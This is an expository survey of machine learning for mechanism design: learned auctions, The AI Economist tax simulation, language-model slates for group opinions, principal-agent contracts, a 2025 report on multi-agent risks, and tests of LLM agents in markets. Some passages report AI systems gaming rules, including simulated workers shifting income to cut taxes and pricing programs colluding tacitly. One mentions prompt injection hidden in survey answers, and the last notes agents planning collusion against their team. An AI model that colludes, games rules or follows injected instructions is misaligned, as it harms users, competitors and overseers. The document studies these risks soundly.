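A second-price auction in effect offers each bidder the item at the highest rival bid. With bids of 10 and 4, the first bidder sees a price of 4 and buys, while the second sees a price of 10 and declines. GemNet likewise computes each bidder's menu from the other bidders' reports alone. But with separate menus, two bidders can buy the same item. If a network set the price at 90% of the rival's bid, bidders with values of 10 and 9.5 would see prices of 8.55 and 9, and both would buy. Training makes such clashes rare. A second program then adjusts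 the prices on a grid of possible values, leaving enough margin to rule out clashes between the grid points too.

The resulting auction is exactly strategy-proof and earned more revenue than earlier exact methods. But the price adjustment takes a lot of computing, and GemNet covers only bidders who value a package at the sum of its items' values or who want a single item. It does not yet handle the combinatorial auctions of Parkes's early work, in which a package may be worth more than the sum of its parts.

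These methods also need data, and most papers in the field assume hundreds of thousands of samples of what bidders are truly willing to pay. A real seller has past bids, which reveal true values only if the past auction encouraged honest bidding. Curry and colleagues knew of no important market that used a mechanism designed with these very general methods. They still thought the potential was large, because Yahoo had gained millions of dollars by tuning a single parameter of its advertising auctions. Researchers have also applied the same approach to matching, data markets and contracts.

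### The AI Economist

A government that sets taxes has a problem similar to an auctioneer's. It can observe what people earn but not what they could earn, and people may work less if it taxes them more. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) trained programs representing taxpayers and the government at the same time. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Parkes wrote the paper with four researchers who had worked on it at the software company Salesforce.

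Their simulated economy, Gather-Trade-Build, has four or ten workers on a two-dimensional map. They collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses that earn between 10 and 30 coins each, depending on the builder's skill. Workers gain utility from coins and lose it through effort, and each extra coin adds less utility the more coins a worker has. A simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year a planner, also a neural network, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets without data on anyone's skill. At the end of the year the simulation divides the revenue equally among all workers.

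Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two goals. The first was an average of the workers' wellbeing that gives poorer workers more weight. The second was productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total of all incomes, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. An economy that produces 100 coins with equality of 0.5 scores 50, and one that produces 80 coins with equality of 0.7 scores 56.

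Training both levels together is unstable because every change in taxes alters what the workers should do. If untrained workers face heavy taxes, they may find that work is never worth the effort and stop learning. The researchers therefore introduced the penalty for effort gradually, then exposed workers to random taxes, and only then let the planner start optimising.

They compared the learned taxes with no taxes at all, with a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax rates (their elasticity). In a simple economy with one decision per worker, where the formula is provably right, the planner learned almost the same rates. In the main four-worker version of Gather-Trade-Build, its taxes beat the Saez tax by more than 8%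 on weighted wellbeing and 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

The Saez formula fell short because it assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's income. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less, although the higher rate did not apply to them. Ordinary statistical estimation gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez tax did best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the better value in their comparison, so they did not put the formula at a disadvantage.

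Workers also learned to game the taxes by shifting income between years. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 20% on everything else. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 80 each year, or 160 in total. One who earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second pays 8 + 104 = 112. This saved tax under the learned schedule because its highest rates were in the middle, on incomes from 39 to 160 coins. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under the US schedule, whose rates rise with income. Gaming reduced the AI planner's revenue, but the planner still collected the most.

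### Simulated workers and real people

The Acton Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, called the project futile. It argued that economics studies people who choose and act, and that human relationships "cannot be reduced to lines of code". It also cited Friedrich Hayek's argument that a decentralised market uses more information than any planner can collect. Prices in Gather-Trade-Build emerge from trade, so the simulation is less mechanical than this criticism implies. Hayek's argument applies more strongly to the workers' preferences, because the programmers wrote them and gave every worker the same penalty for effort.

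An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), includes some evidence from people. The researchers paid Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play the workers, and applied a learned tax schedule without retraining it. The schedule was competitive with the Saez tax on equality and productivity and did better on weighted wellbeing. But people produced less than the simulated workers and often ended up worse off, partly because they reacted more slowly.

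Parkes later co-wrote a less favourable assessment, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by nine authors, mostly from Google DeepMind. They called the results with human participants "somewhat equivocal" and added that voters would be unlikely to accept the original study's plan, which taxed every income level at more than 50% and lower incomes at up to 80%. Zheng and colleagues had themselves written that their conclusions were not meant for the real world.

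The particular tax rates therefore deserve little weight. The criticism of the Saez formula is stronger, because a single economy in which workers affect one another's incomes is enough to show that the formula can miss the best policy. A simulation of four builders cannot show how far the formula would miss it in an actual country.

An alternative is to model real players. In an experiment that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, four people received unequal numbers of coins each round and could pay some into a common fund, which grew before a planner shared it out. Equal shares discourage the richest player from contributing, while shares in proportion to contributions widen the gap between rich and poor players. The researchers recorded people playing under simple rules and trained networks to imitate their play and their votes on the rules. They then trained a planner to win the imitators'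 votes and tested it on new people.

The planner learned to reward contributions relative to what each player had received, and to give almost nothing back to players who contributed less than about half of that amount. Its rule won more votes than either the researchers' proposals or human planners. The method is somewhat circular, because designing a rule requires a good model of how people behave under it, and nobody can observe that behaviour before the rule exists. One solution is to alternate between improving the rule and collecting new human data under it. In a later study, about seven such rounds produced a rule that beat strong human proposals.

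### Collective choices in words

Voting on a redistribution rule still means choosing among options that someone else has drawn up. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, wanted a group's own opinions to produce the options. Parkes was one of seven authors. Their process takes what participants write about an issue and returns a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents them in proportion to their numbers. It relies on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, to answer two kinds of query:

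- A discriminative query asks how a given participant would rate a given statement.
- A generative query asks for a new statement that a certain number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible.

Suppose a slate of five statements must represent 100 people. The process finds the statement whose twentieth-highest rating is highest, adds it to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and repeats with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues proved that the result satisfies a property they call balanced justified representation. For example, whenever 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least "mostly", at least one of them is assigned a statement that he or she rates that highly.

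The proof rests on the first round in which a member of such a group receives a statement. The whole group was present until then, so the model could have produced the statement they all like. It produced one whose twentieth-highest rating was at least as high, and the member was among the 20 people who rated that one highest. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, but it protects only groups of 20 or more, and just one member of each.

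It also depends on the language model answering both queries perfectly. Even a perfect model may be unable to read everyone's opinions at once. If each query covers at most an eighth of the participants, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. Fish and colleagues showed that random samples suffice, with high probability, when opinions have enough structure. The sample size then does not depend on the number of participants, so the process could in principle serve a whole country.

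To check the discriminative query, they had GPT-4 predict 600 ratings that participants had already given. Its predictions were usually within one step of the actual rating on a five-step scale, but they leaned towards the middle. They could not check the generative query as directly, because nobody can find the best possible statement to compare its output with.

The first pilot, with funding from OpenAI, was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. According to the late 2023 version of the paper, 100 US residents supplied the opinions, and a fresh sample of 100 rated the five resulting statements, which stressed privacy, user control and truthfulness. Each person in the second sample was then matched to one statement by fit, with 20 people per statement. Of the 100, 75 had said that their matched statement captured their view "perfectly" and 18 had said "mostly". These ratings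 came from the participants and were not predicted by the model, but the combined 93% covers only each person's matched statement, not all five.

A later version reports an August 2024 pilot on abortion that provides a baseline for such numbers. The researchers also gave GPT-4o all the opinions and simply asked it for five statements. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave their assigned statements an average of 5.31 under the full process and 5.15 under the simple request, so most of the satisfaction did not depend on the full process. Its advantage was clearer for groups that a slate might overlook. By the measure in the guarantee, the largest group whose members would all have preferred a statement from the other slate had five members under the full process and nine under the simple request, both well below 20.

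Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) continued the work without Parkes in a paper also called *Generative Social Choice*. They built a system, PROSE, to produce such slates.

### Participants who know that a program is learning from them

The theorem about slates takes people's opinions as given and does not address whether someone could gain by exaggerating. Fish and colleagues also warned that a participant could hide instructions to the language model in a survey answer, and that the model might be biased against some groups or views. As a safeguard, they suggested that participants vote on both the slate and statements written by participants themselves. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group that the slate had failed to represent.

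Tacchetti and colleagues saw the same danger in learned mechanisms generally, since a rule that works well for the players in its training data may fail against someone who sets out to exploit it. People who know a program will learn from their behaviour may also act differently to influence the final rule. For instance, a taxpayer might work less during a trial to make high taxes look more harmful than they are. GemNet avoids the first problem because its honesty guarantee holds for every possible bid, but no comparable guarantee exists for the learned taxes or the redistribution rule.

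Other limits are political. A planner that maximises votes can sacrifice a minority to please the majority, and its designers still decide whose votes to collect and how to count them. Tacchetti and colleagues pointed out that voting alone leaves out much of democracy, including deliberation and representative leadership. They hoped that language models might help people deliberate as well as vote.

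People may also reject rules that nobody can explain to them. Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive account of their planner's tax schedules. The designers of the redistribution rule deliberately gave their planner no memory, which made its policy simpler to describe but less powerful. Tacchetti and colleagues thought this trade-off between power and transparency might be fundamental. They considered the whole field to be at the proof-of-concept stage and its mechanisms not ready for real-world use, least of all in redistributing wealth or managing public health.

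## Delegation to AI agents and the risks of their interaction, 2024–2026

A firm that hands a job to someone else's AI agent can check the result but not how much effort or computing time went into it, much as a government that sets taxes sees what people earn but not how hard they work. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal wants a task done, and a contract pays the agent according to the observed results. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting, Parkes and two colleagues (2024) extended the theory from single jobs to long sequences of them, in which both sides learn by trial and error.

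### Paying an agent for results

Suppose a success is worth 10 to the principal. Without effort the agent succeeds with probability 0.3. With effort, which costs the agent 2, the probability is 0.9. If the principal pays b for a success and nothing for a failure, the agent makes the effort when

0.9b − 2 ≥ 0.3b

so b must be at least 10/3, or about 3.33. The principal then keeps 0.9 × (10 − 10/3) = 6 on average, compared with 3 if it pays nothing and gets no effort.

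The agent receives 3 on average for effort that costs it 2. A principal that could observe the effort would pay 2 and keep 7. A principal that could not observe it could also keep 7 by paying 7/3 for a success and charging the agent 1 for a failure, but Ivanov and colleagues follow the usual assumption that payments cannot be negative.

A small mistake in a contract can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. At b = 3.30, the agent does slightly better by making no effort, and the principal's average payoff falls from 6 to about 2, less than it would get by offering nothing.

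In the full model, a choice like this arises in every state of a Markov decision process, the same kind of model that Parkes and Singh used for auctions with changing participants. The principal offers a contract, the agent acts, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next state. The algorithm for finding the contracts is short:

1. Start with any contracts, such as paying nothing.
2. Find the agent's best plan under those contracts.
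3. Find the principal's best contracts, given how the agent responds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the contracts stop changing.

Suppose the job above comes in two rounds, and the second takes place only if the first succeeds. On the first pass, the agent expects no pay in round two, so the principal has to offer 10/3 in each round. On the second pass, the agent expects an average profit of 1 from round two. A success in round one is now worth b + 1 to it, so the principal can cut the first payment to 7/3, and a third pass leaves both payments unchanged.

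Ivanov and colleagues proved that the algorithm needs at most T + 1 passes when there are T rounds. In effect, it solves the last round first, and each pass adds an earlier one. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best from every state onwards. This rules out empty threats, so the principal cannot motivate the agent today by announcing a future contract that it would not want to offer when the time comes. A principal that could bind itself in advance would sometimes earn more.

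The proof assumes that both sides can calculate their best plans exactly. In the experiments, neural networks estimated the value of each action from experience. During training, the principal could use the agent's estimates to calculate the cheapest contract that would make the agent choose the desired action. The researchers then tested the contracts on agents whose estimates the principal could not see. On randomly generated decision trees, the principal came within 1–2% of the best possible result, although it recommended the best action in only about 90% of states. The paper also proposes "nudging", small extra payments that keep an agent from deviating when the estimates are slightly off.

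### Contracts for two agents

The harder test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a 7×7 grid for 50 steps. A player earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. The pair therefore loses 0.8 whenever the wrong player takes a coin, but self-interested programs take both kinds. The principal here is a benefactor whose goal is the highest combined reward for the lowest payments.

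Its contracts pay each player according to what both do, and they aim to make the recommended action best whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from Parkes and Wellman's article, for instance, a principal could make cooperation the better choice by paying a cooperating player slightly more than 2 if the other cooperates and slightly more than 1 if the other defects. The mediator in that article needed no money but left mutual defection as an equilibrium. These payments remove that equilibrium but cost the principal about 4 per game.

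In the Coin Game, players under the learned contracts earned as much in total as fully cooperative players, with payments of just over 30% of those earnings. New players trained from scratch did almost as well and followed the recommendations in 80–90% of states. Total earnings were much lower when the researchers spent the same share of earnings as a flat bonus on every reward.

However, the new players were learning programs much like those used in training, and on a smaller grid good performance depended on nudging. Someone also has to fund the payments, and the training phase requires access to the agents' estimates, which competing firms would have little reason to share.

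An agent with a contract that rewards its work still needs to know what its owner wants. In a 2025 paper, Ermis Soumalias, Parkes and others had a language model state preferences on a person's behalf, much as the model in *Generative Social Choice* predicted how participants would rate a statement. If the model misunderstands the person, even a strategy-proof mechanism will act on the wrong preferences.

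### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

Ivanov and colleagues assume a principal who designs the payments. Often, agents from many owners will interact without such a principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what could then go wrong. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published the report in February 2025. The report starts from a premise close to that of the 2015 *Science* article and adds that developers still test AI systems one at a time.

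The report distinguishes three failure modes:

- Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to act together.
- Conflict means that agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none.
- Collusion means that agents cooperate where they should compete.

The paper illustrates miscoordination with its own experiment on two driving programs, one trained on American rules for giving way to an ambulance and the other on Indian rules. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, while two programs without this training did so in 2 of 40.

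Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries; destabilising dynamics; problems of commitment and trust; network effects, such as errors that spread from agent to agent; selection pressures, which can favour badly behaved agents; emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that only the group has; and security weaknesses that arise when agents interact.

Parkes was one of 13 advisers among the 44 authors, who are listed roughly in order of contribution, with the advisers last. He advised on the introduction and the sections about conflict, collusion, information asymmetries, destabilising dynamics, and commitment and trust. Wellman had a larger role and led the section on information asymmetries.

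The report states that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so Parkes may not agree with all of its arguments. It mentions existential risk only briefly and focuses on smaller harms. His role in the report therefore does not show how likely he thinks human extinction is or what regulation he would support.

### Conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues count overfishing as a form of conflict, along with wars and lawsuits. They describe GovSim, a test in which groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. An agent that catches more fish gains now but leaves fewer for everyone later. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

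According to the report, miscoordination should become rarer as agents communicate better, but conflict may get worse because more capable agents are better at pursuing their own interests. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and let its user decide later. One proposed remedy is for agents, or the operator of a system, to learn to pay others for cooperating. The report gives *The AI Economist* as one example, and says nobody had yet transferred such methods to language-model agents.

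The report's main case of collusion is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. These programs adjust prices using data on past prices, competitors and the weather. According to the study the report cites, margins above wholesale prices rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in markets with any competition.

Programs can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two petrol stations together sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, and each earns €50 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents, it takes all the customers and earns €80 in the first hour. But if the other matches the cut an hour later, each earns €40 an hour from then on. Over a day, the first station earns €1,000 if it cuts its price and €1,200 if it doesn't, so a program that tries both will learn not to cut.

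Hammond and colleagues consider the German figures strong evidence of collusion, though the figures show only that margins rose, not what the programs had learned. They add that existing law may not cover such cases, since it is hard to attribute intent to a simple pricing program.

Few remedies have been tested. The report cites a 2022 paper by Gianluca Brero, Parkes and others, which tried to prevent collusion between sellers' programs by using machine learning to choose which seller's offer a shopping platform displays most prominently. The report contradicts itself on another remedy, changing the smallest step by which a price can move. It cites the same study in one passage as showing that larger steps obstruct collusion, and in another in favour of smaller ones.

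### Private information, instability and commitment

The report explains information asymmetries with the used-car market. Suppose half of all used cars are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half $4,000, but only the owners know which are which. Buyers will then pay at most $7,000. An owner who wants at least $8,000 for a good car keeps it, buyers realise that only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $4,000. Making agents more intelligent would not by itself solve this, because the owner of a bad car still has a reason to hide its condition.

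Software allows some new solutions. A seller might show confidential records to a buyer's program if the program could prove that it would erase them afterwards, which no human inspector can reliably promise. The report also points to peer prediction, including the 2016 mechanism by Shnayder, Parkes and their co-authors, for cases where nobody can verify what an agent reports.

The report's example of destabilising dynamics is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs worsened the crash but did not cause it. When a falling price makes programs sell, the sales push the price down further, faster than people can react. The report suggests automatic pauses in trading, which already exist on stock exchanges, and possibly limits on how often agents may update what they have learned.

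It also cites a finding that when automated bidders keep adjusting their bids in second-price auctions, the bids may never settle at the bidders' true values, even though honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy. This result is more awkward for mechanism design because a strategy-proof rule does not always produce honest behaviour among programs that are still learning. It also supports the objection that markets may not reach equilibrium.

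Commitments are useful because they make promises believable. Contracts need a principal that will pay, and the mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma works because its commitment cannot be changed. But the ability to commit also lets a program make believable threats. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. It was intended as a deterrent, but once triggered it would have left little chance to stop the launch, so a false alarm could have been catastrophic.

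The report therefore recommends that people remain able to intervene in high-stakes decisions, but adds that this may not be enough. In 2003 the operators of an automated American missile defence system had a minute to override it but trusted it instead, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. For ordinary commerce, the report recommends identifiers that let agents build up reputations, and commitments that the parties can renegotiate when circumstances change.

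The report also discusses liability, which Parkes had raised in 2015. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or could reasonably have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. When several agents contribute to a harm, existing rules on joint liability could help divide responsibility, but only once it is clear who is responsible for each agent.

### Testing agents in markets

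Parkes and Wellman suggested in 2015 that economic theory might fit AIs better than it fits people. Language models made it possible to test this directly, and the results so far are mixed.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two Llama models in single-item VCG auctions, which are the same as second-price auctions. Each model was tested in 30 trials, with three agents who valued the item at amounts such as 40, 65 and 90. The agent with the highest value always won. With one model, that agent bid its exact value in all 30 trials, but with the other it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

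These errors cost nothing here, since any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65. But if the rival had bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost the item and missed a profit of 10. Two small models are weak evidence about language models in general, but they show that an efficient result can hide dishonest or careless bidding.

A larger experiment tested matching, where people often misreport their preferences even when honesty is best. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash represent participants in markets with five applicants and five places. They ran each combination of rules, model, preferences and setting 100 times. Each applicant's agent knew everyone's true preferences and submitted a ranking that did not have to be honest.

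One of the rules was deferred acceptance. Applicants apply to their first choice, each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. No acceptance is final until the end, which makes the rule strategy-proof for applicants. In the two sets of preferences that allowed a comparison, the agents ranked honestly 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% for human participants in an earlier experiment.

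This supports the 2015 prediction, with some qualifications. Top trading cycles, a rule under which applicants in effect exchange their priorities, is also strategy-proof, but Gemini's rate of honesty under it was mostly only 70–90%. Gemini was more honest under a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof. Honesty was also slightly lower when the researchers described the same market as one for jobs instead of schools or nurseries, a change that should not affect a rational agent.

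The agents sometimes named a mechanism and its best strategy although their instructions mentioned neither. They may therefore have been honest partly because economists have written so much about these mechanisms. If so, they might do worse under an unfamiliar mechanism, such as one that a neural network has just designed.

Rules still worked better than leaving the agents to negotiate. Hoshino and colleagues called a result stable if no applicant and place would both have preferred each other to their actual matches. In every setting, deferred acceptance produced stable results in at least 86% of runs, while negotiation between randomly paired agents produced them in at most 60%.

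An agent's honest report of its abilities is of little use if its estimate of them is wrong. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of completing 93 programming tasks. The models succeeded at similar rates, between 75% and 81%, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both completed 81% of the tasks, but their average estimates were 63% and 93% respectively. Most models also greatly underestimated how much computing they would need.

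Fradkin and Krishnan then calculated what each model should charge for a task if a failure cost it $2. The lowest price at which it breaks even is

(computing cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

where p is its estimated chance of success. Ignoring computing costs, a model that puts its chance at 63% needs about $1.17, while one that correctly puts it at 81% needs only $0.47. The buyer's maximum price was a random amount between $0 and $1, so the underconfident model would never get the job and the other would get it about half the time.

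In the simulation, GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions and earned $0.006 per task. It would have earned $0.385 per task if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Telling the models about their past performance improved their estimates but not their average profits. Better incentives would not have helped, because the payment rule already gave the models no reason to lie. The main difficulty was valuing the tasks, just as valuation was the main difficulty in Parkes's early work on combinatorial auctions.

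In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that agents in cooperative teams sometimes planned to collude against the team's goal but often did not carry out the plan.
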